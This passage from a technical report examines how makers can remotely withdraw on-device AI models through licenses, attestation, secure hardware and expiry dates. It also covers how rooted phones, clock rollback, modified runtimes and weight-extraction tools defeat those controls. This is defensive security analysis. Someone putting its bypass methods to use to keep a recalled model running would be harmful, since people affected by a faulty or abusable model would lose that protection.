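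Google Play's licensing service gives developers no direct way to refuse one model version. The signed reply includes the app's version code, but a model that the app downloads separately has its own version. Developers can't shorten the validity time either, because the license server computes it, according to a mailing list post by a Google engineer (Johns, 2010). For a free app, Google sets the validity time to the largest number the field can hold, so the app never needs to check again. The service is therefore little use for withdrawing a model from a free app.

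A developer can add the missing control on their own server. Google's *Adding Server-Side License Verification to Your App* recommends that the app forward Google Play's signed reply to the developer's server, which then checks the license. The app could also send its model version, and the server could refuse to issue a token if that version had been withdrawn. The developer would then control the safety license, with Google Play supplying the proof of purchase.

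### Apple's encrypted models

Core ML, Apple's system for running models inside apps, controls access to a model with a decryption key rather than a yes-or-no license check. Apple's *Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) explains that a developer encrypts the model with a key that Apple's servers generate and store. The first time the app loads the model, the operating system fetches the key and saves it securely. Apple told developers that the device would never need to fetch the key again. The file on disk stays encrypted, and the decrypted model exists only in memory.

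A phone must be online the first time it loads an encrypted Core ML model, but it can then run the model offline with no time limit. The accepted answer in the developer forum thread *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* suggests loading the model as soon as the user first opens the app, when they probably still have a connection.

Requiring a key protects the model from copying but is a poor way to disable it remotely. A developer can give each model its own key, so in principle Apple could withhold the key for one version. But this would stop the model only on devices that hadn't yet fetched the key, and Apple's presentation describes no way for developers to withdraw one.

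Reports from developers suggest that devices do sometimes fetch keys again. In *Fetching decryption key from server failed*, a developer describes models that failed to load after an app update because the key server returned an error. In July 2025, a developer reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load* that encrypted models had stopped loading in a released app, with no change to its code. Another developer reported the same failure for all of their team's production users, said it had cleared up by the next day, and suspected an outage at Apple.

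If every phone had kept its key as Apple described, existing users should not have noticed. "All users" may have meant everyone who tried to load the model for the first time, or the system may sometimes discard stored keys. Either way, a developer can't be sure whether a phone will fetch the key again, and so can't rely on withholding the key to stop a faulty model or on the stored key to keep a working one running.

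### Access keys for speech and language models

Some companies sell on-device models as part of an SDK, a package of software that other developers build into their apps. Picovoice sells speech and language models this way. Its engines, including the *picoLLM Inference Engine* for language models, process the user's data on the device but contact the company's servers to validate an access key and check the customer's usage against their plan.

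Picovoice's FAQ confirms that the engines need a connection to check the license, but doesn't give the time between checks or how long an engine can run without one. A developer who wants to promise offline use would have to ask Picovoice or test it. The key belongs to a customer's account, not to a model version, so rejecting it because of one faulty model could also stop that customer's working models.

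Argmax, which sells a speech SDK, requires apps on its Pro plan to connect once every 30 days to renew the device's license. If Argmax withdrew a model from Pro customers by refusing renewals, a phone that had renewed the day before could still run it for another 29 days. This method wouldn't work on the Basic plan, which needs no renewal and works offline indefinitely after the model download. Enterprise customers can request a fully offline arrangement.

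Argmax's *Proxying license server* includes a sample license request, which lists the device type, app, operating system version, SDK version and license number. Argmax could use the SDK version to refuse a particular release of its SDK, but the request has no field for the model's version. The document also shows developers how to handle the request in their own code, so a developer could send it through their own server, along with the model's version, and refuse withdrawn versions there.

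Microsoft's offline speech software links the license more closely to the model. In Microsoft's *class EmbeddedSpeechConfig*, the command that selects a speech recognition model takes both the model's name and the text of its license. A maker who added a version and an end date to that text could let one model expire without affecting the others.

### One device with a seven-day lease

Suppose a phone has the token shown earlier, with a seven-day lease and a three-day grace period. The phone renewed its lease on 6 December (day 0), and the maker withdraws version 3.2.0 on day 1. The phone contacts the license server only when its lease ends.

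If the phone is connected, it requests renewal on day 7, is refused and stops the model, after six days of exposure. If it is offline, it can't renew on day 7, so it enters the grace period and stops the model on day 10, after nine days of exposure. The table compares this license with a disable flag that the phone fetches once a day and applies immediately.

| The phone's connection | Flag alone stops the model | License alone stops the model |
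|---|---|---|
| Always connected | By day 2 | Day 7 |
| Offline from day 1, back on day 5 | Day 5 | Day 7 |
| Offline from day 1, back on day 8 | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Offline from day 1, never back | Never | Day 10 |

A license takes longer than a disable flag to turn off a feature on a phone that is online or soon will be. The license helps when the phone stays offline for longer than the lease and grace period combined, or when someone deliberately blocks the maker's server. In a freeze attack, for example, an attacker can hide a disable order but can't produce the new signature needed to renew the license.

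If a connected phone checked with the license server every day, its exposure would fall to about a day. The daily check would then serve the same purpose as a flag, but the server would have to sign a separate reply for each device. A maker who needs both speed and a deadline should publish a flag and start refusing renewals on day 1.

If the phone had renewed its license just before the withdrawal, it could run the model offline for almost the full ten days. A shorter lease would reduce that time but lock out a larger number of healthy devices.

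The feature also stops on day 10 on an offline phone whose model works properly. A license is therefore worth requiring only where a wrong answer does more harm than a missing feature. A maker might let a photo-caption model run offline forever but want a deadline for a model that reads medicine labels aloud. The license must also expire. Once the phone has stored an Apple-style key that stays on the device, the key gives the maker no more control than a disable flag alone.

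### When the license server fails

If a license server fails for long enough, every device with a lease loses its model, even if the device's own connection is perfect. Features controlled by a disable flag keep running when the flag's server fails, unless the maker has made the flag fail closed. A maker that requires licenses should therefore design for server outages. In June 2025, developers in the thread *App Attest Suddenly Failing in Production* reported that Apple's service for checking app integrity had been failing for more than ten hours. One said it was the second such outage they had faced.

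Renewing early gives the maker more time for repairs. If the phone in the example renewed every day, it would have at least six days of lease and three of grace left when an outage began, so the maker would have at least nine days to restore the server. A phone that waits until its lease ends could have only the three days of grace. If many such phones received their tokens on launch day, they would also all request renewal a week later. Each device should choose a random time to renew and wait longer after each failed attempt, so that a recovering server doesn't receive every request at once.

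A wrong reply from the license server can do more damage than no reply. During the failure in July 2025, Apple's key server replied that it had found no records, which looks more like a refusal than a lost connection. A runtime that treated this reply as a refusal would skip the grace period and immediately stop a model that had nothing wrong with it. The runtime should accept a refusal only if the maker has signed it and it names the model version, and should treat any other failed renewal as no reply. Someone who blocks or corrupts a real refusal could then keep the model running only until the grace period ends.

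The maker can also prepare a backup that issues short-term licenses. RevenueCat, which manages in-app purchases for other developers, describes a similar arrangement in *Problems connecting to Apple services* (2026). When Apple's receipt server went down in July 2026, RevenueCat gave affected customers temporary access. After the server recovered, RevenueCat processed the purchases again, and each temporary grant either became a real purchase or expired.

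For a model license, the backup server could issue two-day tokens without checking whether the customer has paid. It must still check the list of withdrawn versions, or it would renew licenses for faulty models during an outage. That list is short and contains no customer data, so the maker can keep a copy there and update it whenever they withdraw a model.

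## Attestation checks and rooted devices

A license server can refuse to renew a faulty model's license, but the phone's software has to stop the model from running, and on a rooted phone someone may have changed that software. Attestation gives the server evidence about the software before the server sends anything the phone needs, such as a model, a decryption key or a new license. The evidence comes from secure hardware, a protected part of the phone that the operating system can use but can't alter.

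### From the server's challenge to the model

Suppose an Android phone asks the maker's server for version 3.2.2 of a summarisation model. The server replies with a challenge, a single-use random number like the nonce in a license request. The app passes the challenge to the secure hardware, which creates a new key pair, keeps the private key and issues a certificate for the public one. Android has offered this function, key attestation, since version 7.0, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation*.

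The certificate contains the challenge and a description of the phone. A simplified version might look like this:

```
{
  "challenge":         "7f3a90",
  "security_level":    "StrongBox",
  "bootloader_locked": true,
  "boot_state":        "verified",
  "boot_key":          "c41d08",
  "os_patch":          "2026-11"
}
```

The boot values come from the phone's last start, when the bootloader checked the operating system's signature and passed the result to the secure hardware. According to GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, the signed result includes the boot state, the key that verified the system and the version of the system's partitions. Someone who has modified the operating system can't simply edit these values, because the secure hardware fills them in and signs them.

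The server then checks the certificate behind the signature. According to Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials*, a key inside the phone's hardware signs the certificate, and its chain leads back to a root key that Google holds. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to confirm both the root and the security level, because without these checks the certificate could have come from ordinary software. StrongBox, the level in the example, means a separate tamper-resistant chip. The server should also check Google's list of revoked keys. *Aegon* (2026) describes how Google can revoke a compromised device's attestation keys, after which new statements from that device fail the check.

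Finally, the server compares the description with the maker's policy. If the phone passes, the server can send the model, or encrypt a model's decryption key so that only this phone's hardware can decrypt it. If the phone fails, the server sends nothing.

### What the statement proves

A passing attestation verdict shows that the phone started an operating system the server recognises. It can also identify the app that made the request, so the server can refuse a license to a copy whose license check has been removed. Both checks matter for a remote shut-off because an unmodified system and app will apply a disable order as their makers intended.

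The attestation verdict doesn't show that the model behaves well. If the maker's model writes false headlines, a phone running it still passes every check because the file is genuine.

Passing an attestation check doesn't show that the phone will carry out a disable command next week. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) points out that current attestation services measure software when it loads but don't check it while it runs. An attacker can therefore take over after a clean start. The Linux kernel, the core of Android, is a large target, with about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *FlexServe*. After such an attack, the hardware could keep reporting a clean start until the phone restarts.

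Researchers have tried to extend attestation to the running model. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a timer inside the secure hardware triggers a check in which a protected program copies a few randomly chosen layers of the model and looks for a watermark in them. A maker could give each version its own watermark and have the hardware reject withdrawn versions, but the hardware would first need information on which versions were withdrawn.

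### Google's Play Integrity

Developers can leave much of this work to Play Integrity, a Google service that returns a signed verdict on the device and the app. *I-HITL* (2026) explains that the app verdict shows whether the app matches the one distributed through Google Play. For the device, Google has three verdicts. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the rules that took effect in May 2025:

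| Device verdict | Bootloader | Operating system | Security updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Locked or unlocked | Any, including a rooted system, if key attestation is present | No requirement |
| Device | Locked | A certified image from the manufacturer | No requirement |
| Strong | Locked | A certified image from the manufacturer | Within the last year, for all partitions |

A maker who wants to know whether a phone will apply a disable flag should probably require the device verdict rather than the strong verdict, which also excludes phones whose only problem is a missing update. Google estimated that adding the update requirement would reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, so a maker who insisted on a strong verdict could lock out many unrooted phones.

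Google leaves developers to decide how to respond to a Play Integrity verdict, and suggests treating devices differently according to how far they can be trusted. For phones that get only a basic verdict, offering a cloud model would be safer than shortening the license, because the user of a rooted phone can bypass a one-day license as easily as a seven-day one.

Play Integrity limits an app to 10,000 requests a day by default. If a million phones each renewed a license once a week, they would make about 143,000 requests a day, and the app's maker would have to ask Google for a higher quota. The 2025 rules also require Google Play to have installed or updated the app. Android Enterprise's *Google Play Integrity API behavioral changes* warns of effects on devices that companies enrolled through a QR code or zero-touch setup, which are common ways to set up work phones.

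### Apple's App Attest

Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* describes how App Attest uses a one-time attestation followed by repeated checks called assertions. For the attestation, the app creates a key pair in Apple's secure hardware. The developer's server checks the challenge, the app's identity and the certificate chain up to Apple's root, then stores the public key. Later, the app signs important requests with the private key. Each signature comes with a counter that must be higher than the last one, so an attacker can't resend an old request.

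The server also checks the app's version and how it was distributed, for instance through the App Store. If a faulty model ships inside an app, the maker could refuse licenses to that version of the app. If the app downloads the model separately, it would have to include the model's version in the request it signs.

App Attest gives the server less information about the operating system than Play Integrity does. *I-HITL* points out that App Attest doesn't report on the system's integrity, so a developer has to assume that the iPhone hasn't been jailbroken (rooted). *Extending Layered Attestation* describes both services as reporting on the kernel, but Apple's instructions support *I-HITL*, since they list no check of system integrity for iPhones. On a Mac, the server can confirm that the key's access policy requires two of the system's main protections to be on.

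A jailbroken iPhone could also produce valid signatures for modified apps on other devices. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes an approximate count of the keys a device has attested over 30 days, which developers can use to look for this. A high count suggests that one phone is serving many others, though Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone.

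### Checking at download and at renewal

A maker can check a phone once, before it downloads the model, and then let the model run without further contact. This suits features like those Google offers through AICore, which Google promises will work the same without a reliable connection. But the check only controls who receives the model, so a phone that passes in March can still be running it in June, when the maker discovers a fault.

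A download check catches many owners who unlock the bootloader after downloading the model. Unlocking normally resets an Android phone, so the owner has to download the model again and fails the check. An intruder who exploits a kernel bug doesn't need to unlock the bootloader, so the model stays on the phone and the download check doesn't run again.

The maker can instead require a fresh attestation at every license renewal. Mozilla's code for Firefox for iOS uses a similar pattern, in which the browser attests once to a server and then signs each request. When the model runs on the device, a failed check stops only the next license, whereas it would stop the next answer if the model ran on the server. Suppose a phone renews a seven-day license on 6 December and someone roots it on 7 December. If the phone fails its check on 13 December, it gets no new license or key, but it already has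 the weights and may no longer enforce the old license's end date.

A check can also fail at a bad moment on a healthy device. DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, recommends repeated attestation for medical equipment, but with a safe fallback so that a scanner doesn't stop abruptly with a patient inside. A phone feature can likewise finish the current transcription before it switches off.

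Neither schedule works while a phone is offline, but its secure hardware can still sign statements. In Aegon, phones sign receipts for web content that AI agents read, store the receipts and submit them later in batches. A late check works for receipts because the server can still reject them, but it can't undo answers that a faulty model has already given.

An offline phone can't get a new challenge from the server, so the server has no proof of when the phone signed its attestation. The phone can't reliably check its own attestation either, because whoever controls a rooted phone also controls the program that would check it. Until the phone reconnects, the maker's setting determines whether an incomplete check allows the feature (fail open) or blocks it (fail closed), but a rooted phone may ignore that setting too.

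### Why Gemini Nano is missing from unlocked phones

Google applies a check of this type to Gemini Nano. In August 2024, soon after the Pixel 9 went on sale, owners who had unlocked their bootloaders found that some AI features had stopped working. Android Authority's *PSA* (2024) lists Pixel Screenshots, Call Notes, Pixel Studio and AI weather reports, on both Pixel 8 and Pixel 9 phones. Schoon, in *Google seems to disable some AI features on Pixel 9*, agrees about most of these but reports that Pixel Studio still worked on unlocked phones, though it could break after further changes. Pixel Screenshots couldn't download its models on an unlocked phone even if the owner hadn't rooted it.

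Both outlets suspected a check on Google's servers. Keverenge (2024) gives a more specific explanation from the Android journalist Mishaal Rahman, who said that Private Compute Services, the program that handles AICore's downloads, had begun to require key attestation before downloading the model. A phone with an unlocked bootloader fails that check and does not receive the weights.

Google later documented the rule in *Get started with Prompt API*, a guide for developers who want to send their own prompts to Gemini Nano. There, Google lists the error 606-FEATURE_NOT_FOUND and adds that the interface "does not support devices with unlocked bootloaders". The same error appears when AICore hasn't finished downloading its configuration, which usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours. An app that receives the error can't tell whether the problem is temporary or permanent, so it may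 keep telling the owner of an unlocked phone to wait.

The guide doesn't give a reason for the rule. Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2025) presumes that phone makers impose such limits to hinder debugging and restrict what an attacker could learn about the software. It notes that Sony disabled some camera processing on unlocked Xperia phones about a decade earlier. Google may well have adopted the rule to protect its model from copying, without considering recalls.

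The rule still helps with a recall, because Google never has to switch off a model that an unlocked phone didn't receive. However, Android Authority reported in 2024 that some owners had regained a few features on unlocked phones, with varying success, and that relocking the bootloader was the only reliable fix. Relocking resets the phone again, so the owner has to set it up from scratch.

### What control of the operating system defeats

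A disable flag is the easiest control to defeat, because someone who controls the operating system can change the stored flag or the runtime that reads it. The flag's signature prevents forged commands, but a person can keep the model running without forging one.

The owner of a rooted phone can't forge a license renewal but can change the runtime that checks for one. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in research on tying a model to a single app. They describe MMGuard, a system in which the model's weights give correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature. MMGuard protected 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to startup. However, the app's own code derives the key and runs the checks, so an attacker can study and alter that code.

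An expiry date takes effect without a message from a server, so a user can't prevent it by blocking messages. It depends on the phone's clock and a program that compares that clock with the expiry date, and the operating system controls both.

Encrypting the weights gives more protection, since root access doesn't help if the phone has never received the key. But a phone that is allowed to run the model has to decrypt the weights into memory, where the operating system can read them, and someone who saves a decrypted copy no longer needs the maker's key.

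A hardware-bound key makes this harder because nobody can copy it to another phone. According to A-SIT Plus, which develops attestation software, Android also wipes such keys or makes them unusable when someone unlocks the bootloader or when the system fails its startup check. An encrypted model left on the phone would then be unreadable.

An intruder who exploits a kernel bug leaves the bootloader locked, so the hardware-bound key still works and the hardware will decrypt the model for the compromised system. The key can't protect weights that have already left the secure hardware, even though the key itself remains protected.

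### How well apps have protected their models

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, an early large study of model protection, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained on-device models. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

The team then tested some of the apps that did encrypt their models, using ordinary analysis tools on their own phones. They selected 82 apps, got the AI feature to run in 29 and recovered decrypted models from 18. The paper gives the success rate as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. This rate can't be taken as an estimate for all apps, because the team chose the Chinese apps partly for the popularity of their models and couldn't trigger the AI feature in most of the sample. Many apps shared models, so recovering models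 from these 18 affected 347 apps.

Licenses were no better protected, because developers usually shipped the license file inside the app, where others could copy it. The team found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same license, including one license that appeared in the apps of 12 companies. A maker who relied on a shared license to withdraw a model might not know which companies' apps would stop working.

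The researchers contacted 12 companies, and five replied. One was waiting for hardware that could encrypt models securely. The recovered models were at most 20 megabytes and did jobs such as recognising faces and reading ID cards. The study therefore shows how apps protected small models around 2020, before phones commonly ran language models.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews a large study that recovered 48.81% of models from app packages, or 33.83% counting each unique model once. More advanced methods, which read a phone's memory or observe its hardware, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps. But the paper also covers DeMistify, an automated tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. DeMistify runs a model through the app's own code and can get past license checks.

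DeMistify's result matters more for a shut-off, because a device owner who wants to keep a withdrawn feature only needs the app to keep running it, not the weights that a competitor would need to copy the model.

Root access also exposes models that belong to the operating system. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) examined Apple's built-in models, which do jobs such as sorting text messages and ranking contacts. Apple doesn't document the format of these files, and extracting them with a program takes a firmware image or a jailbroken device. The researchers used both. Apple can replace a faulty model in a system update, but the update doesn't affect copies already extracted.

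### Running the model inside secure hardware

A maker can run the whole model inside the secure hardware to keep decrypted weights away from the operating system. Many phones have TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for Android and apps and a secure world that Android can't read. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) proposes a design in which only the secure world can decrypt and run the model, the same role the enclave has in Offline Model Guard.

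Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as storing keys, but a language model needs gigabytes of memory and an AI accelerator. Wu and colleagues explain that phones assign the accelerator to the normal world because switching it between worlds would also mean switching the state of its driver. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the accelerator processed a short prompt in 1.94 seconds in the normal world. The main processor took 30.06 seconds in the secure world, longer than most people would wait for a summary to begin.

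Two recent prototypes remove most of this delay. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) loads the weights into the secure world while the model is already computing, and puts a small driver there so that both worlds can share the accelerator. Compared with unprotected models, the first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average and the rest of the answer was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. FlexServe lets Android manage the memory without being able to read it. It produced the first word about ten times faster than a basic TrustZone design, and other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance. Both teams used development boards, so results could differ on a phone running many apps.

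Neither prototype is a complete off-switch. Both teams excluded attacks that only block the system, because these don't reveal the weights, but someone trying to avoid a shut-off order would use that kind of attack. The program in the secure world would therefore have to require a renewed license and time the lease with its own clock, which would have to keep running while the phone was off. AttestLLM's protected timer is a step toward this.

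The owner also has physical access to the phone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that secure areas of this type protect against hostile software but aren't designed to withstand a physical attack. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory because TrustZone doesn't require the phone to encrypt it.

A maker could protect only a small part of the model instead. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which keeps 0.002% of a model's weights in secure hardware. Without those weights, the model's accuracy falls to 10%. Withholding so few weights would be an easy way to disable a large model, but Huang and colleagues caution that an authorised phone has to reassemble the working model, and an attacker may then recover it.

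These methods are not yet common. Huang and colleagues found no widely adopted software that lets developers run ordinary models in secure hardware without extra work. Vinjam and Narukulla still presented licensing weights to a device's secure hardware as a new idea in August 2026.

### Whether rooted devices are too few to matter

A maker might reasonably ignore rooted phones if they are rare, but their number is hard to establish. Google estimated that its 2025 rules would change about 0.4% of device verdicts. That figure excludes the many rooted phones that would have failed under the old rules too.

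Suppose 10 million of a maker's phones have a faulty summariser, and 50,000 of them are rooted while 300,000 have been offline for a month. If the summaries are misleading, they mainly harm the person reading them. Most owners of rooted phones chose to take control of them, and many will leave the disable flag alone because they don't want a broken summariser either. The maker would help more people by reaching the offline phones than the rooted ones.

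The argument is weaker when an intruder has rooted the phone, because the owner hasn't accepted any risk and may not know that the phone no longer receives shut-off orders. The argument is weaker still when the fault harms other people, for example if a call assistant records callers without telling them.

The argument fails when someone can use the model to harm other people. For example, a voice feature with a broken filter might imitate anyone from a short recording. Suppose the maker turns it off on all but one of 10 million phones, and a scammer owns that one. The scammer can keep making calls with it, or copy the weights to a server and share them, so the harm no longer depends on how many phones are rooted.

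Sun and colleagues found the same liveness detection model in 81 apps. Banks and lenders use liveness detection to check that a camera is pointed at a living person and not a photograph. An attacker who extracted the model from any one of these apps could study how to fool them all.

If scammers can freely download a voice model as good as the maker's, a copy that survives the maker's shut-off on a rooted phone adds little danger, because the shut-off would not have stopped scam calls anyway. But if the maker's model is much better than the free ones, a single rooted phone is enough to defeat the recall, and the maker should consider keeping that feature on a server from the start.

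### Secure phones that fail the check

Refusing modified phones also affects people who changed their operating system to make it safer. A phone running GrapheneOS with a relocked bootloader and regular security updates fails Play Integrity's device verdict, which requires a certified image from the manufacturer. A certified phone that hasn't had a security update for two years can pass, so a maker who relies on this verdict would refuse a model to the better-protected phone.

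The usual reply is that a maker can't inspect every version of Android. Google certifies devices after hundreds of compatibility tests and offers no assurances about the rest. A locked bootloader doesn't guarantee that a phone will obey disable flags. Someone could build a system that gives its owner full control, sign it with their own key and then lock the bootloader. The phone would start that system, which could ignore every disable flag.

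A maker has good reason to refuse unknown systems, but the secure hardware lets its server recognise known ones. The attestation certificate includes the key that verified the operating system, so a maker can accept GrapheneOS's published keys and reject a homemade system. Google allows any developer to use key attestation directly, without Play Integrity. The maker would have to keep a list of accepted keys and check that each system enforces disable orders. That is modest work for one or two well-known systems, but too much to do for every hobby project.

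App developers can't decide which phones get Gemini Nano, because Google controls the download. Google's documented rule mentions only unlocked bootloaders, and refusing those phones is easier to defend because their owners can replace the operating system at any time. Passing a check today is therefore weak evidence of what software the phone will run after the next restart. Some of these owners only want to test a new release of Android, and an app can still offer them a cloud model if they agree to send their data to a server.

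## Setting an expiry date on the model

An expiry date needs no message from a server, because the runtime only has to compare today's date with the one in the model's package. Models that work correctly stop on that date as well as faulty ones.

The package could include a small signed file like this one:

```
{
  "model":        "message-summary",
  "version":      "3.2.0",
  "weights_hash": "9be1f4",
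  "not_before":   "2026-12-01T00:00Z",
  "warn_after":   "2027-02-15T00:00Z",
  "not_after":    "2027-03-01T00:00Z"
}
```

The signature covers the dates and a fingerprint of the weights, so a user can't edit the date or attach a later date from another package to the faulty weights. As with a license, the runtime should check the date before each inference.

A runtime that doesn't recognise the expiry field might skip it and run the model forever. According to Microsoft's *License and Policies*, a player using PlayReady, the company's copy-protection system for films and music, must understand the expiry date in a license before it can use that license. A model's runtime could likewise refuse any package with a field it doesn't recognise.

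If the maker discovers a fault on 8 December, a phone that stays offline can run the model for another 83 days, until 1 March. A connected phone can stop much sooner because the maker can send it a disable flag.

### Fixed, extendable and soft dates

If the date is fixed, a device can keep the feature only by installing a new package. This suits a preview model that the maker already plans to replace. The runtime can't change the date, so staff can't accidentally extend a faulty model's life. But if the maker goes out of business, every copy will stop working on the expiry date, even if the model still works well.

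If the expiry date is extendable, the maker can move it by publishing a small signed file that contains the fingerprint of the weights and a later date, such as 30 May. After finding a fault, the maker stops publishing extensions for that model and lets it expire. Unlike a license bound to one device, the same extension works on every device, so an administrator can carry it on a USB stick to computers on a closed network.

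Publishing an extension early gives devices more time to fetch it, but also lets a faulty model keep running for longer. If the maker publishes an extension on 1 February that lasts until 30 May, and discovers a fault the next day, a phone that has already fetched the extension can run the faulty model offline for another 117 days.

After a soft date, the model keeps running, but the app warns the user or offers fewer features. In the example above, the app could start asking the user on 15 February to connect before 1 March. A translation app could keep translating menus but stop translating medicine labels. The user can ignore a warning and the model still answers, so a soft date isn't an off-switch. It is more useful as notice of a hard date.

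### Renewing without downloading the model again

Renewing a large model by sending it again uses a lot of data. Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano takes up 4 GB, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*. Google sends the whole model with every update, partly because computing and applying the differences between such large files can be slow.

If a maker sent a 4 GB package to one million devices every 90 days, the devices would download 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) each cycle, or about 16 petabytes a year. Each download would take about 53 minutes on a connection of 10 megabits per second, even if the weights hadn't changed.

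A signed extension of 4 kilobytes avoids this. Sending it to all one million devices would take about 4 GB in total, as much as sending the full model to one device.

### Chrome's validity period

Chrome can set a time limit on some of its smaller models, such as the one for phishing. Chromium's *models.proto* (2019) defines how Google's server describes these models to the browser. It includes a field for how long a model remains valid on the device. Another field, `keep_beyond_valid_duration`, makes Chrome ignore that limit. Google can therefore decide for each model whether Chrome should remove it because of age alone.

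The limit is a length of time, not a calendar date, so two browsers that download the same model a week apart would lose it about a week apart. The copies don't all stop at once, but Google can't tell when the last one will expire unless it knows when the last browser downloaded the model.

An older version of Chromium's storage code compared each model's expiry time with the computer's clock when the browser started, and deleted the files of any expired model. It gave a default expiry time to any model that didn't have one. It didn't check the date again when a feature loaded a stored model, so someone who left the browser open could keep using an expired model.

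Chrome also removes Gemini Nano if a user hasn't met its eligibility criteria for 30 days, and Google says these criteria may include using the model. This frees disk space but helps little with a recall, because a faulty summariser that someone uses every day would stay installed.

### When the clock is wrong

An expiry date works only if the device's clock is roughly right. Android normally gets the time from the mobile network or the internet. The Android Open Source Project notes that both need a connection, which isn't always available, and that users can turn automatic time off. On an offline phone, someone could run a model that expired on 1 March by setting the date back to February.

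A flat battery can have the same effect by accident. Devices usually use a battery-backed clock to keep time while switched off. If that clock has lost its value when an Android device starts, the system has to estimate the date. Tate's *Be more comprehensive about boot time RTC check* describes a change that made Android consult several dates it already has, including the date the maker built the operating system, which Tate expected to be at most about two years old. A tablet that has been in a drawer could therefore start with last year's date and run an expired model until it connects to a network.

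A device's clock can also be set too far ahead. A change to Android's automatic time detection, in code hosted by the e Foundation, rejects dates from before the system was built but sets no upper limit. A device could therefore accept a wrong date in 2040 and disable a model that has not expired.

Google's TrustedTime gives Android apps a more reliable clock. Fapohunda and Boullanger (2025), in *TrustedTime API*, explain that it periodically gets the time from Google's servers and counts forward from there using the device's internal clock. Changing the date in the phone's settings doesn't affect the result. Each timestamp includes an error estimate, because temperature and battery level can make the internal clock drift.

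After a restart, TrustedTime provides no timestamps until the phone has connected to the internet. The sample code in Google's *Play Services Time API* uses the ordinary system clock in the meantime, with a comment that this may not suit every app. It would not suit an expiry check, because a user could set the date back, restart in airplane mode and run the expired model. If the runtime instead required a trusted timestamp to run the model, a passenger who restarted a phone on a plane would lose access to a model that was months from expiring. Fapohunda and Boullanger also warn that someone using advanced techniques can still tamper with the time.

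The runtime can catch simple clock tampering by storing the latest time it has seen. Thales' *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* describes a commercial version of this. The license manager reads the computer's clock when it starts, then counts its own running time, so changing the clock while the manager is running doesn't affect licenses. After a restart, it compares the clock with the last time it recorded. If the clock is more than 24 hours behind, it blocks software with time-limited licenses until the clock catches up. The 24-hour margin allows for people who use the software in different time zones.

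A stored time can also lock out an honest user. If a computer starts once with its date set to 2030, the license manager may record 2030 as the latest time, and correcting the date would then block the software. Thales lets the software vendor fix this by exchanging files with the customer. A company that makes millions of phones would need an automatic fix, such as a signed correction from a server.

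A user can also make the stored time advance more slowly. If the count stops while a tablet is off, its owner could set the clock back to the last recorded time at every start. A 90-day period is 2,160 hours, so at two hours of use a day the model would last almost three years. Few people would bother, and the trick would gain little on most phones because they stay on nearly all the time.

A more determined user could restore an old copy of the stored time, as with the cancelled license tokens described earlier. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* recommends giving each license a start date as well as an end date. If a user turns the clock back to August, an August license works again but a September one doesn't. The `not_before` field in the example package sets a start date for a model in the same way. A user can still revive a faulty model by turning the clock back, but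 can't run newer models until the clock is corrected.

Signed files from the maker can also move the stored time forward. If a phone accepts a setting that the maker issued on 7 December, the date must be 7 December or later, whatever the phone's clock shows.

PlayReady allows time-limited licenses only on players with a trusted clock. According to Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks*, this can be either a tamper-resistant hardware clock that a trusted server sets or a clock that the player regularly checks to make sure it has moved forward. Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* describes an option in the older Windows Media system for devices whose clocks had lost the time. The device could estimate the time from its last secure time and keep playing for a grace period, which was zero hours by default. A model maker could allow 48 hours, which would cover a restart on a plane.

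### Firefox's add-ons in May 2019

In May 2019, Mozilla accidentally disabled most Firefox add-ons by letting a certificate expire, although the add-ons themselves had not changed. Firefox loads an add-on only if it has a valid signature, and nearly all the signatures depended on the same intermediate certificate, which linked each add-on's own certificate to Mozilla's root key. This certificate expired just after 1:00 UTC on 4 May according to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), or at midnight according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*.

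Some of Mozilla's staff knew the certificate was about to expire. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) explains that the teams who ran the signing servers believed Firefox didn't check certificate dates. The teams who wrote the checking code knew that Firefox ignored the date on each add-on's own certificate, but may not have realised that it still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The testers didn't know they needed to test for this.

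Each browser rechecked its add-ons about every 24 hours, at different times for different users, so the add-ons didn't all fail at once. Mozilla quickly sent out a change that suppressed the recheck, to protect browsers that hadn't yet rechecked their add-ons.

Mozilla issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again. Signing more than 15,000 add-ons again would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some of them by hand. The root key was in an offline security device, so an engineer had to drive to it. Mozilla also got the new certificate wrong a few times, and each attempt took an hour or two to test.

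Mozilla began sending out the certificate less than nine hours after noticing the problem. It used Normandy, a system for running research studies in the browser. Firefox checked Normandy every six hours, and most users had the fix within another 6 to 12 hours. Normandy couldn't reach people who had turned off studies or usage statistics, or anyone using Firefox for Android, so Mozilla also released an ordinary browser update. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

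### Second-generation Chromecasts in March 2025

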